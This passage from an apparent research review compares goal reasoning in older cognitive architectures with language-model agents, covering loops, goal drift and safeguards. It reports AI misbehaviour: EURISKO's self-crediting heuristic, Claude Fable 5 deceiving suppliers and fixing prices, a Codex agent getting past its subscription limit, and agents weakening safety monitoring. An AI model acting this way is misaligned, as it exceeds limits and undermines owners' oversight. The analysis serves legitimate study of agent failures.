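4. It adds the new goal to its pending goals, changes or deletes others if necessary, and selects one to give to the planner.

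*Goal Reasoning* (Aha, 2018) describes a test of this method on a small underwater vehicle. The vehicle's goals were to reach a starting point, survey an area and return to its launch point. During the survey, it encountered a simulated surface vessel. In some trials the vessel produced only engine noise. In others it also sent sonar pings, which meant it was hunting for the underwater vehicle.

The agent had not expected either sound, so both caused discrepancies. It attributed the engine noise to another vessel nearby, which did not call for a new goal, and continued the survey. It concluded from the pings that the vessel was hostile, so it formulated the goal of reaching a safe point, gave this goal a high priority and left the survey area. When the pings stopped, it concluded that the vessel had gone and resumed the survey.

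The explanation step lets the agent treat the two surprises differently. An agent that reacted to every discrepancy the same way would either flee from harmless boats or ignore hostile ones.

Soar would not necessarily reach an impasse in this situation, because the vehicle had the knowledge it needed to continue its survey, even though continuing had become a bad idea. A Soar programmer could write rules that propose retreating when the agent detects a ping, but universal subgoaling would not generate those rules.

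MIDCA, a cognitive architecture that Michael Cox and colleagues developed, includes goal formulation as one of its basic processes. It has one process for generating goals in response to events in the world and another, which reasons about the agent's own thinking, for changing goals it already has. Cox describes such a change as a function

β(*s*, *g*) → *g*′

The function β takes the situation *s* and the agent's current goal *g*, and returns *g*′, the goal the agent should pursue next. Suppose a ship's goal is to deliver cargo. If a storm approaches, β might replace that goal with reaching shelter, then restore the delivery goal when the storm has passed. β can also return *g* unchanged, since many surprises do not matter.

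The current goal is part of the input because the same state can call for different responses, but some agents leave it out. *Deep Goal Reasoning* (Yuan and Munoz-Avila, 2021) analyses systems in which one neural network selects goals and another chooses actions to achieve them. It describes a corridor in which an agent has to visit the far end twice before it leaves through the exit. A goal network that sees only the current state, and always picks the same goal in that state, sends the agent to the same place after every visit to the far end, so the agent either leaves after one visit or never leaves. A network that also receives a record of earlier states can solve the task.

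### Results in simulated naval and air operations

Molineaux and colleagues built an agent called ARTUE and tested it in the TAO Sandbox, a simulation for training US Navy officers. Auslander, Molineaux and colleagues had adapted the simulation for experiments with agents (*Towards Research on Goal Reasoning with the TAO Sandbox*, 2009). Molineaux and colleagues found that ARTUE performed well and that each of its components, including explanation and goal management, contributed.

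Experts wrote the rules that determined which goals ARTUE adopted in which situations and how important each goal was. Powell, Molineaux and Aha (2011), in *Active and Interactive Discovery of Goal Selection Knowledge*, point out that ARTUE could not respond to situations its rules did not cover. They built a version, T-ARTUE, that started without these rules and learned from an expert's answers. When it was unsure, it described the situation, listed the types of goal its planner could accept and asked which to pursue.

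The researchers compared T-ARTUE with the original in two scenarios. In Sub Hunt, the agent had to deal with submarines, mines and a ship in distress. In Iceberg, it faced a storm, an iceberg and a sinking vessel. T-ARTUE trained on 30 trials of each scenario, with a program acting as the expert. The researchers repeated the training ten times.

| | Sub Hunt | Iceberg |
|---|---|---|
| Trials before T-ARTUE held 90% of ARTUE's performance | 5 | 15 |
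| Average questions to the expert over 30 trials | 26.9 | 11.2 |

The expert also corrected T-ARTUE after each trial. Performance improved more slowly when the expert missed some mistakes, but the long-term effect was small. With no corrections, T-ARTUE sometimes failed catastrophically because its questions could not reveal a wrong assumption it had made early on.

Some of these mistakes were about which conditions called for a goal. T-ARTUE might learn to seek shelter when there were signs of a storm and a helicopter was at a particular position, although the helicopter was irrelevant. Being able to formulate new goals also gave the agent another way to end up with outdated ones. At first, it didn't notice when it had finished a rescue, and kept the rescue as its goal instead of going on to port.

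Aha also reports tests of a program that controlled aircraft in simulated long-range combat. Its designers gave it a set of desires, such as keeping itself safe and disrupting enemy movements, and a goal specified how far to satisfy each one. The program checked for seven kinds of discrepancy, including an incoming missile, low fuel and an unexpected chance to attack. It won 165 and lost 5 of 200 four-on-four battles against RIPR, an agent that former fighter pilots had helped design.

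The two programs differed in many other ways, so this large margin does not show how much changing goals helped. For example, the new program could also predict the results of its plans and recognise what enemy aircraft were doing. A better comparison tested the new program against versions of itself with simpler components. It won 127 battles and lost 50 against a version with every component simplified. It also beat each version with a single simplified component, so changing goals probably helped, as did the other components.

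### Did the agents invent these goals?

| Agent | Surprise | Response | Who supplied the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTUE | Signs of a storm | Shelter the ship | Experts, as a rule |
| T-ARTUE | Signs of a storm | Shelter the ship | An expert, in answer to a question |
| Underwater vehicle | Sonar pings | Go to a safe point | The designers, as a rule |
| Combat program | An enemy aircraft on its flank | Change the balance between its desires | The designers, as desires and rules for changing goals |

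In each of the first three cases, somebody had decided in advance which goal the agent should adopt in that situation. The combat program had more freedom, since its rules worked on general desires and its planner predicted which tactic would satisfy them best. But its designers had chosen the desires, and experts had written the tactics.

The learned goal selectors that Yuan and Munoz-Avila analyse have a similar limitation. The network learns when to select each goal, but the list of goals stays fixed for the lifetime of the system. Adding a goal would, in principle, mean retraining the network on everything it had experienced.

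A goal can still be new even if its type is not. The TAO Sandbox allows new ships to appear during a mission, so a rule about vessels in distress could lead an agent to rescue a ship that nobody had in mind when they wrote the rule. These agents also have a good claim to autonomy by Covrigaru and Lindsay's standard, because they choose between independent top-level goals. They choose when to pursue a goal and what to apply it to, but people supplied the kinds of goal they can have.

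### EURISKO and the heuristic that credited itself

Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO did more to set its own agenda. Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, conceived it in 1976 to discover useful concepts and new heuristics, or rules of thumb, in fields such as mathematics and circuit design. It was not a cognitive architecture in the usual sense, because Lenat did not present it as a model of the mind and it could rewrite its own methods of control.

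Lenat's *EURISKO* describes a program that kept lists of tasks, which its heuristics could add to. When he gave it the concept of a battle in Traveller, a game about designing fleets of spaceships, the concept had no examples, so a general heuristic added the task of finding some. Lenat had told the program to work on games, but he did not have to write this task himself.

EURISKO stored each concept as a record with labelled slots. One slot, Worth, held a rating from 0 to 1,000. Another named the concept's creator, which could be a person or a heuristic. Lenat recorded creators so that the program could look for patterns, such as how well a new heuristic's products turned out. Heuristics were concepts too, so they had ratings, and other heuristics could examine and change them.

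*Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) describes a run in which Lenat noticed that the rating of a newly created heuristic kept rising, which suggested that it was especially valuable. The heuristic did no useful work. It searched for the highest-rated concepts and put its own name in their creator slots, so it received credit for other heuristics' discoveries.

Johnson does not report how Lenat dealt with this heuristic. Lenat's usual safeguard was to inspect the program's work himself. During the Traveller project, he reviewed the results after about every 12 hours of machine time and removed heuristics he considered invalid or undesirable. This could remove a heuristic that falsely credited itself, but another could do the same thing as long as heuristics could change the creator slots. A more lasting remedy would be to keep those records where no heuristic could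 alter them.

The heuristic that Johnson writes "had learned how to cheat" did not need a goal of getting a high rating. EURISKO produced new heuristics by modifying and combining old ones, and kept those that scored well. It would therefore keep a heuristic that happened to raise its own score, even if that heuristic contributed nothing.

The same kind of search made EURISKO good at Traveller. Under the rules of the 1981 tournament, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, for example from 370 people to 100. EURISKO therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit on the crew left enough people to run the ship. Its fleet won the tournament. Lenat wanted EURISKO to win, so he was happy for it to exploit loopholes in the game. The heuristic, however, exploited a loophole in how EURISKO measured its own progress.

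Lenat had also hoped that EURISKO would improve its own control code, but he reports that its attempts always caused bugs. Johnson adds that a new heuristic sometimes did little except trigger itself, which put the program into an endless loop.

### Did any of them seek resources or protect themselves?

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Stephen Omohundro argued that capable goal-seeking systems will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers prevent it. A destroyed agent cannot achieve its goal, and more energy, money or computing power would help with almost any goal. Agents that set their own subgoals seem like a natural place to look for this tendency.

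Several of these agents protected themselves or gathered resources. The underwater vehicle fled from a hostile vessel, the combat program monitored its fuel and safety, and the agent in Pollack's version of Tileworld refuelled. But the designers had built in each of these concerns, so this behaviour is not evidence for Omohundro's argument that an agent will develop such concerns by itself while pursuing some other goal.

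Lenat writes that EURISKO's users could "request but never demand". The program put a user's interruption on its task list with very high priority and normally dealt with it quickly, but only because its rules of courtesy required this. Lenat designed it that way, so what might look like resistance to human control is not evidence of a drive that the program developed by itself.

If these agents really did not develop such drives, one possible reason is that setting subgoals is not enough to produce them. A subgoal in Soar lasts only until the agent settles a particular decision. A pilot agent that cannot choose between two forms of attack needs a reason to prefer one, and more fuel would not provide that reason. Remote Agent's planner reserved power for the engine, but only as much as its plan needed. It had no reason to collect power for goals it did not yet have.

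The other possibility is that these agents lacked the knowledge and actions needed to form such goals. Means-ends analysis turns an unmet condition into a subgoal, which is the kind of reasoning Omohundro's argument relies on. Staying on could become a subgoal like any other if a planner's model specified that the agent must be running to act, that it might be switched off, and that some action would prevent this. Remote Agent planned with a model of a spacecraft and could send only commands that the existing flight software accepted, so it had little opportunity to work out that a shutdown would end its mission, or to prevent one.

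Because of the second explanation, the absence of these drives is only weak evidence against Omohundro's argument, which is about much more capable systems. The first still matters, because it means that an agent's ability to create subgoals does not by itself show that it will seek power or resist being switched off.

EURISKO's self-crediting heuristic suggests another way to reach a similar result. Other things being equal, the program gave priority to higher-rated heuristics. A heuristic that inflated its own rating could therefore get more computing time without any plan to do so.

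An experiment could help distinguish between the two explanations for the planning agents. Researchers could give a planner an ordinary task, an accurate model of its own power supply and off switch, and actions that affect both, but no rule about protecting itself. They could then repeat the test without the model, and again without the actions. If the agent protected itself only when it had both the model and the actions, this would support the second explanation. If it had both and still did not protect itself, although doing so would have helped it finish the task, self-protection must require something more than subgoaling.

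## Do agents built on language models fail in the same ways?

Soar, ACT-R and BDI systems store a goal in a data structure that the architecture handles in a fixed way. A language-model agent stores its goal as text, and the model generates the next action from that text. Some of the older systems' failures recur in these agents, though often for different reasons, and at least one has largely disappeared in newer models.

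### Where a language-model agent keeps its goal

On each turn, the agent's software sends the model a text called the context. It begins with instructions, which usually state the goal, and continues with a transcript of the agent's actions and their results. The model replies with an action, such as a search or a command. The software carries out the action, adds the result to the transcript and sends the longer text back. The model keeps nothing else between turns, so if a fact is missing from the context, the agent has to look it up or do without it.

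Long tasks exceed the maximum length of the context. The software then compacts the transcript by replacing older parts with a summary. In *LCM*, Ehrlich and Blackman (2026) describe a system that also keeps the original messages in a database, where the agent can find them again, though it is not guaranteed to. In *Same Context, Different Agents*, Sourati, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a stricter method. After every step, their agent rewrote a short memory containing the goal, the finished work, the values it had computed and the open questions.

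Many agents also keep a to-do list in a file, which resembles a goal stack except that nothing enforces it. Soar deletes a substate when the impasse that caused it ends, whereas an item on a to-do list stays until the model edits the file. If a user cancels a feature, the item "write tests for the feature" can remain on the list. The model can also work on something that isn't on the list.

Delegating subtasks to sub-agents comes closer to a stack. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) describes how Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, lets the model start a sub-agent for a subtask, send it further input, wait for it and close it. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) says that an ordinary sub-agent in Anthropic's Claude Code starts with a fresh context, while a "fork" inherits everything its parent had. In *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026), sub-agents at the same level share no memory, and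 each returns a structured record of its result.

Like a Soar substate, a sub-agent has a temporary workspace and returns only its results. But a change in a higher state can end a Soar substate at any moment, whereas a sub-agent with a fresh context has only a written copy of the request. If new information reaching the parent makes the request pointless, the parent has to close the sub-agent explicitly.

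When an agent does a subtask itself, often nothing separates that work from the rest, because every intermediate step stays in the same transcript. *Spine* (2026) argues that agents should mark the boundaries of subtasks whether or not they delegate them, as Soar has always done.

Fan and Lan (2026) compared ten older architectures with eight families of agent software and 42 more specialised systems in *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*. They found that the newer systems had versions of many of the old mechanisms, often developed independently, but lacked some combinations of them. For example, Soar recognises different types of impasse, works on each in a separate workspace and stores the solution for reuse, but none of the newer systems reviewed did all three. Nor did any fully combine lasting intentions with rules for reconsidering them. Fan and Lan did not test whether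 adding these combinations would improve performance.

### Repeated work

In 2023, users of AutoGPT, one of the first widely known language-model agents, reported that it got stuck in endless loops. Repetition is still common. Mert Cemri and colleagues included it in their taxonomy of failures, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied this taxonomy to agents that carry out investigations and found that repeating earlier steps was the most common failure for every model.

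An agent can repeat itself even when it works alone. Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured this in *DeLoop* using CodeGym, a set of tasks that require many tool calls. They counted a loop whenever an agent made the same call as before, with the same details, and got the same result. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), by contrast, treats repetition as a failure of agents that share a process, and one that does not arise when each agent has its own context.

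In one run, an agent had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It had one tool to find an unvisited server and another to mark a server as visited. It found a server and searched again without marking it, so the search returned the same server. The agent then searched a third time.

This run used Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The table gives the share of the model's runs that contained at least one loop. A token is a word or part of a word, so 4,096 tokens are roughly 3,000 words.

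| What the agent could see of its history | Runs with a loop |
|---|---|
| Everything | 29.0% |
| A summary of older steps once the history passed 4,096 tokens | 57.3% |
| The same, with a limit of 2,048 tokens | 64.7% |
| Summaries that also kept an explicit record of past actions | 52.0–62.7% |

Chen and colleagues then tested whether losing the record of an action causes an agent to repeat it. They took 300 histories and made two versions of each, one with the agent's latest call and its result and one without them. They sampled the next action eight times from each version. The agent repeated the call in 3.3% of samples when the record was present and in 48.8% when it was missing.

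This closely resembles what Cooper saw when he made Soar forget. The program solved a subgoal, lost the answer and solved it again. But a quarter of the runs with summaries repeated a call that was still in the context word for word, along with its answer. That has no close parallel in Soar, where a result in working memory normally ends the impasse that called for it.

These limits are very tight, since some current models accept more than a million tokens, so the rates probably overstate how often agents loop in ordinary use. The definition also counts some sensible checks as looping, such as when an agent looks twice to see whether a program has finished and it is still running.

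It is also unclear how much harm loops do. Across six Qwen and Gemini models, an average of 59.5% of runs with a loop failed, compared with 33.4% of runs without one. But hard tasks may cause both loops and failures. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to avoid loops, the share of runs with a loop fell from 57.3% to 6.1%, but the success rate rose only from 25.1% to 25.9%, which suggests that this model's loops mostly wasted steps. The training helped the larger Qwen3-32B more, raising its success rate from 37.7% to 44.8%. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* reports that Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps in 71% of its successful investigations and 59% of its failed ones.

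The way an agent plans also affects how often it repeats itself. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash often repeated the identical search after it failed or returned nothing. On two sets of questions, the model repeated a call in 30–45% of tasks when it planned one step at a time, compared with 1.9% and 5.9% when it planned all its steps in advance.

Stronger models still sometimes repeat actions. Sourati and colleagues ran seven models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 1,514 questions whose answers were in files, databases and web pages. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash repeated an identical action in 28–29% of runs. Rewriting the memory after every step made repeated actions more common in all groups of models, including the strongest.

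### Loops without a limit and endless delegation

Some loops come from the program around the model. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that keeps calling a model as long as the model outputs a request for another web search. Each request makes the transcript longer, and the program sets no maximum, so the loop ends only if the model stops requesting searches.

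Hou and colleagues built a tool to find such loops in source code and ran it on 6,549 agent projects. They confirmed 68 of the 74 cases it flagged, in 47 projects (about 0.7%). The tool looks only for missing limits that are visible in the code, so it would not find an agent that repeats the same steps until it reaches a limit, as many of Chen and colleagues' agents could.

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases from 2023 to 2026 in which agents overran their budgets, from 21 projects, including AutoGPT. In the worst case, a user reported about $2,150 of unintended spending. The paper also includes 47 related reports, such as requests for a spending limit. Of the 110 entries, 27 involved repeated retries and 11 involved delegation to several sub-agents. Khan chose projects partly because they had reported such problems, so the catalogue shows that the failure recurs but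 not how common it is.

The nearest equivalent of Soar's no-change regress is endless delegation. Ehrlich and Blackman describe how an agent can hand its whole task to a sub-agent, which hands the same task to another, so that no agent does the work. As in Soar, each level faces the same problem as the one above and adds nothing to it. But Soar creates a substate because it has no rule for what to do, whereas a language model delegates even though it could usually have started on the task itself.

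Ehrlich and Blackman do not report how often this happens, and current software usually stops it early. Claude Code allows sub-agents three levels deep, and *Recursive Agent Harnesses* has the same limit by default. A depth limit does not prevent an agent from starting too many sub-agents at each level. If every agent starts five, three levels contain 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 sub-agents.

### Goal drift

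Goal drift is a gradual departure from the goal an agent was given. *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) measured it in a simulated investment fund. The agent was told either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and could not do both. It then received news articles and emails with arguments for the other goal, but no direct instruction to switch. The drift score compared the agent's investments with those it made without this pressure. An agent that put 80% of its budget into shares suited to its goal without pressure, and 60% with it, scored 0.2.

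All four models drifted when the instructions merely stated the goal. With profit as the goal, their scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93, and the two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted most. Telling the agent that profit was its "one and only goal" and that it should ignore emissions removed most of the drift.

That wording helped less when the agent had to switch strategy. In a second test, the agent's goal was to reduce emissions, but its instructions told it to pursue profit first as a step towards that goal. When the fund reached a certain size, the agent was supposed to notice, sell the polluting shares and buy cleaner ones. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought no unsuitable shares in 240 runs, even after 64 steps. Agents were more likely to keep the polluting shares they already held than to buy more of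 them.

In Altmann and Trafton's model, a goal weakens simply because time passes. Arike and colleagues tested whether something similar explains the agents' drift by replacing the profit phase with meaningless text of the same length, and most models drifted much less. They then kept the messages to the agent but replaced its replies with nonsense. The agents increasingly produced nonsense themselves, which suggests they were copying the pattern of their earlier replies. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, so it remains tentative.

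The instruction was in the context throughout, so "forgetting" describes the agent's behaviour better than its cause. Interference is a closer comparison, but in ACT-R a new goal competes with older goals, while here the instruction seems to compete with a long record of the agent doing something else.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and added harder tests. In one, a newer model took over after GPT-4o mini had drifted for 30 steps. In another, the instructions changed partway through without notice.

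| Test | Models that followed the right goal | Models that often did not |
|---|---|---|
| 30 steps of pressure | All the newer models | GPT-4o mini |
| Taking over from a drifting agent | GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning |
| Instructions reversed after 15 steps | GPT and Gemini 2.5 Flash models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning | Qwen3-235B, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without it |

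The newer models no longer showed the original failure, but many of them picked up drift from another agent's history. This could matter in practice, because a stronger model may continue work that a weaker one began. Menon and colleagues ran each fund test only ten times, and the effect of taking over another agent's work was quite different in a second simulation, set in a hospital emergency room. The models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, so later ones may do better.

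Business simulations test whether agents can stay on task for much longer. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test by the company Andon Labs in which an agent runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year. The agent manages stock, prices, suppliers and daily fees over many millions of tokens, compared with about 100,000 in Arike and colleagues' experiment. The main concern in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, a June 2026 account of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, was that the model pursued profit by deceiving suppliers and planning to make a competitor dependent on it. This is almost the opposite of drift, because the agent kept its goal but ignored limits that its owner would probably have wanted.

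### Tasks that change midway

The goal-switching tests are also the best evidence here on stale subgoals, because the temporary goal stops being needed partway through. In Menon and colleagues' version, agents had to minimise emissions first and then pursue profit. The newer models consistently recognised when to switch, but some failed to act fully on the new goal. When they took over from GPT-4o mini after a long emissions phase, most put new money into profitable shares but did not sell the low-emission shares the fund already held.

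The investing agents' failures had a different cause from Soar's stale subgoals. The simulated pilot kept its defensive attack because nothing connected the departure of an enemy aircraft to its stored count. The investing agents often stated the right goal and had the information they needed, but they did not clean up after the old goal. This is closer to the cook who leaves for the hospital with the stove still on. Deleting a subgoal in Soar would not have fixed this either, because the shares would still have to be sold.

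These experiments change the task but not the facts. A closer match to Wray and Laird's test with the moved block would change a fact the agent had already relied on, without telling the agent, and check whether it revised every decision that depended on that fact. This could be harder than switching goals for an agent that keeps its decisions as sentences in a summary, because it may have no record of the reasons behind them.

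### Conflicting goals

Menon and colleagues also gave agents two contradictory goals, first instructing them to maximise profit and then telling them in a user message to minimise emissions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the original instructions in every run. Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning, seldom did.

This conflict has little in common with the Sussman anomaly. The builder of the block tower could achieve both goals by ordering its steps properly, but no order of steps would satisfy both the instructions and the user, so the agent has to decide whose instruction to follow. TacAir-Soar seldom had to make that decision, because its programmers had specified how it would receive orders. A language-model agent reads its owner's instructions, a user's requests and the contents of a web page as text in the same context, and any of them can contain something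 that looks like an order.

A Codex user's forum post, *Codex run consumed 80% pro-plan + $700 through recursive scope churn*, describes a closer parallel to the Sussman anomaly. The agent was using a scanning program to identify which files its task covered, while also repairing the scanner. Each repair changed the list of files, so the agent had to count and check them all again. The list grew from 35 entries to 66, 69, 73 and finally 112, and the agent revised its plan nine times.

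Work on one part of the task kept undoing another part, as it did when STRIPS put A on B too early. Finishing the scanner before making the list would probably have avoided most of the repetition. This is one user's account of one run, so it shows only that the failure can still happen.

### Persisting too long and giving up too soon

Sourati and colleagues describe an agent that kept working after it had its answer. GPT-5.5 normally needed five to seven calls to work out which of four stock exchanges had the mining firms with the highest average value. When it had to rewrite its memory after every step, it recorded the same answer by the ninth call, then used about 300 more actions to verify it. Under Rao and Georgeff's definitions, an agent can drop an intention once it believes it has succeeded, but this agent kept treating the question as open.

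Persistence can also take an agent past a limit meant to stop it. *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, a report by another Codex user, describes an agent that used up its subscription allowance, then wrote a program to continue through a pay-per-use service and spent $453 in a day. The user had prohibited one other way of reaching the model but had not thought to mention this one. In October 2026, OpenAI described agents that had read routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and suggested excessive persistence as one possible explanation.

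Single-minded commitment allows this behaviour, because the agent could still achieve the goal another way. Remote Agent could not have done the same, because its set of commands was fixed. A coding agent that can write and run programs can create actions that its owner never listed.

Other agents stop too early. In Sourati and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash gave up in about 15% of runs, saying that no relevant data existed. By then they had usually looked at every type of source they needed. At least one of the three strongest models solved 80% of the tasks they abandoned. These agents dropped goals because they wrongly believed them impossible, a mistake that Rao and Georgeff's definitions permit.

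Strong models can make this mistake when another agent checks their work. GPT-6 Astra answered a question about identity theft and fraud reports in four calls. When a planner divided the work and a verifier checked it, the verifier rejected a table because it was labeled "Fraud and Other". After 41 calls, the system reported that nobody could determine the answer.

### Goals shaped by training and scores that agents can game

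To learn why a Soar agent preferred one action, a programmer could look for the rule responsible. A language model's preferences also come from training, and instructions do not always override them. Sourati and colleagues told every agent to compute its answers from the data, but GPT-5.5 answered 54% of the questions without using any tools. When they forced it to act first, it ran one action and then gave the same answer it would have given anyway. They call this a habit, because the model was more than twice as accurate on the questions it did investigate.

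Training can also make some kinds of pressure more effective. Developers train models to be helpful, and Arike and colleagues found that agents drifted more readily when an email presented the other goal as a way to be helpful than when it bluntly demanded a change.

Models with similar tasks can also differ in the methods they use. Andon Labs found that in a version of Vending-Bench where agents compete, Claude Fable 5 proposed fixing prices, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not. In other simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. Nobody had to give it a goal of deceiving suppliers or controlling competitors. Both were ways to make money, which was its task, so this does not show that it sought power for its own sake.

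Developers often train models by rewarding answers that score well with a grader, which may be a test program, a person or another model. This also rewards any answer that scores well without doing what the developer wanted. EURISKO's self-crediting heuristic was an early case, but Soar and the BDI systems had little exposure to this problem, because people wrote most of their knowledge and the systems did not learn by maximising a score.

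Sourati and colleagues' results show how unreliable a grader can be. The verifier approved 87% of the wrong answers from the three strongest models. Dividing the work among several agents raised these models' scores for carrying out the expected steps by 11 points, while their accuracy fell by 5. This was not gaming, because nobody was training the models on those scores, but a developer who did so would be rewarding agents for looking thorough while their answers got worse. Lenat could find the heuristic responsible for the cheating in his program and delete it, but a tendency that a language model learns in training is spread across billions of numbers, so there is no single entry to delete.

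## Which of the old safeguards work in agents built on language models?

Language-model agents repeat their work, delegate endlessly and keep checking finished answers. Researchers built remedies for similar failures in older agents, and current software already includes some of those remedies. Few of them have been properly tested there, and the best evidence concerns simple rules for when to stop.

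### Comparing old and new agents

The comparison between language agents and cognitive architectures largely began with Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*. They treat a language model as a kind of production system because a production rule turns one string of symbols into another, and a model turns a text into the same text plus a continuation. Unlike a rule, which specifies its result, a model gives each possible continuation a probability and samples one. Cognitive architectures had supplied the control that production rules needed, so Sumers and colleagues suggest using similar control to turn a language model into an agent.

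"Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents" describes an agent by its memories, possible actions and decision procedure. The paper mentions impasses only in a footnote, so its framework carried over Soar's general layout more than Soar's safeguards.

Soar's own developers have made similar comparisons. In a 2025 paper, Wray, Kirk and Laird look in current agents for cognitive design patterns, which are solutions that recur across older architectures, and use the missing ones to predict where the agents will fall short. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) argues that these templates are effective and cites successful agents that already resemble them, though those agents may have succeeded for reasons unrelated to the resemblance.

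Fan and Lan judge more exactly what has carried over by giving each mechanism a level based on how much of it operates in a current system.

| Level | What the current system has | Example |
|---|---|---|
| D0 | A similar idea or label | A step called "reflection" |
| D1 | An operation with a similar role that a program can call | A memory interface |
| D2 | Explicit records and components | A stored record of an intention |
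| D3 | A trigger that makes the software act | A robot that asks for help when it is too uncertain |
| D4 | Experience that changes how the mechanism acts later | Memory operations that improve through training |

The step from D2 to D3 matters most for safeguards. A to-do list that the model can ignore would probably reach only D2. It would reach D3 if the software refused to start work on a cancelled item.

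Fan and Lan found at least one current system at level D3 or D4 for nine of the ten older architectures. They scored the most advanced example they could find, often a research prototype, so the levels do not show how common a mechanism is. They found five combinations of mechanisms missing.

| Combination | What it would do | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Choose memories by weighing how accessible, useful and costly each one is | Worse recall, or extra work for memories the agent never uses |
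| Failure | Identify the type of impasse, solve it in a protected workspace and store a reusable solution | Wrong diagnoses, damage to the main task or no reuse |
| Attention | Make information compete for a small shared workspace, and learn from the results | No gain over simply retrieving the most relevant items |
| Commitment | Keep an intention until a stated condition ends it, while allowing a change of method | Stale commitments, constant switching or stopping too early |
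| Uncertainty | Carry one estimate of uncertainty through the whole task, and use it to allocate effort and decide when to stop | Extra cost without less risk |

The list of missing combinations originally had six entries. One, on choosing and repairing learned skills, came off the list because a system called GraSP already had all of it. The list could change again, because nobody has yet independently repeated the coding behind it. Nobody has tested whether the missing combinations would make agents more reliable.

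### Step limits

Of the old safeguards, current software has adopted limits most directly. According to Hou and colleagues, the agent-building toolkits LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI and the OpenAI Agents SDK let programmers cap the number of steps. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 20–50 steps as a typical cap. A step limit also catches wide searches that Soar's depth limit missed, because it counts every action and not just the levels of nesting.

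LangChain tells LangGraph users that reaching the step limit often means an infinite loop, but that a complex program may reach it without a fault, as could also happen with Soar's limit. If there is no fault, the programmer can raise the limit.

A toolkit's limit helps only if it covers the right loop. Hou and colleagues found that programmers leave limits out, set them badly or put them outside the code that repeats. In the web-search program described earlier, one instruction ended the inner loop, which read the model's requests, but the outer loop kept calling the model.

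Many agents rely on something other than a step count to stop. *λ_A* (2026) examined 663 agent configurations from GitHub and found an explicit cap on iterations in 86 of them (about 13%). The rest may still have limits, because the toolkits have other ways to end a run. One is to watch for a particular phrase in the model's output, which works only if the model writes that phrase.

Telling an agent how much of its allowance remains is not enough to make it finish in time. *CodeClash* (2025), a benchmark in which models edit competing programs, allows 30 turns and one dollar per round of editing and reports the running totals after every step. The models almost never reached the spending limit, but some often ran out of turns.

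The *Hitchhiker's Guide* also recommends checking for lack of progress. The software can stop an agent and hand the task to a person if the agent's last three outputs or file states are identical, or if the same error keeps coming back. This check resembles the General Problem Solver's test for repeated subgoals, but it would miss an agent that rewords the same failed search each time.

A tighter limit saves more money but ends more runs that would have succeeded. *EET* (2026) describes a method by Gao and Peng that sets the first limit at the 25th percentile of turns used in earlier runs and allows one extension to the 50th. If new tasks take as long as the old ones and the agent doesn't adapt, even the extended limit will cut off about half the runs.

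### Recovery from an impasse

A language model has no equivalent of Soar's impasse, because it can always sample another continuation, even when it lacks relevant knowledge. The surrounding software therefore needs its own test for being stuck, such as an error message, a repeated action or low confidence.

Fan and Lan describe several systems that each do part of what Soar does at an impasse. PALADIN sorts tool errors into types and chooses a recovery for each. Shepherd records a run so that another program can return to an earlier point and try something different without destroying the original. Reflexion has an agent write feedback on a failed attempt and use it in the next one. KnowNo, the system behind the robot that asks for help, comes closest to detecting a tie.

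These parts give less protection when used separately. Recovery can change the agent's files before anything has checked the diagnosis. A stored lesson such as "use the other search tool" may leave out the circumstances in which it was good advice. Soar's learned rules at least had explicit conditions, though they too could omit an important one.

Fan and Lan propose comparing the full combination with simply trying again. If retrying recovers from as many failures, or if the stored solutions cause harm, the extra machinery isn't worth adding. They also suggest removing one part at a time to find out whether the protected workspace, the automatic trigger or the learning produces any improvement.

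### Cancelling stale subtasks

Fan and Lan's entry for Soar covers impasses, substates and learning, but not the goal dependency set, which deletes a subgoal when a fact it depends on changes. Their review therefore does not show whether any current agent has this safeguard.

GraSP has a safeguard similar to Soar's response to changed facts. It arranges a task as a graph of steps, each with stated preconditions and effects, and checks every step. If a check fails, GraSP attempts a limited repair, and makes a new plan if the repair fails. These checks should catch a changed fact if a later step lists it as a precondition. Soar reacts to the change itself, even when the agent is only using a conclusion it drew from the fact earlier.

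Copying Soar's method exactly would be difficult. Suppose an agent books a hotel because it is near a conference, and the conference then moves. Soar could trace the choice of hotel to the conference's address, because it records which facts each rule matched. A language model generates its choice from the whole transcript, so a strict list of everything that could have affected the choice would include all of it. Almost any change would then cancel almost every subtask.

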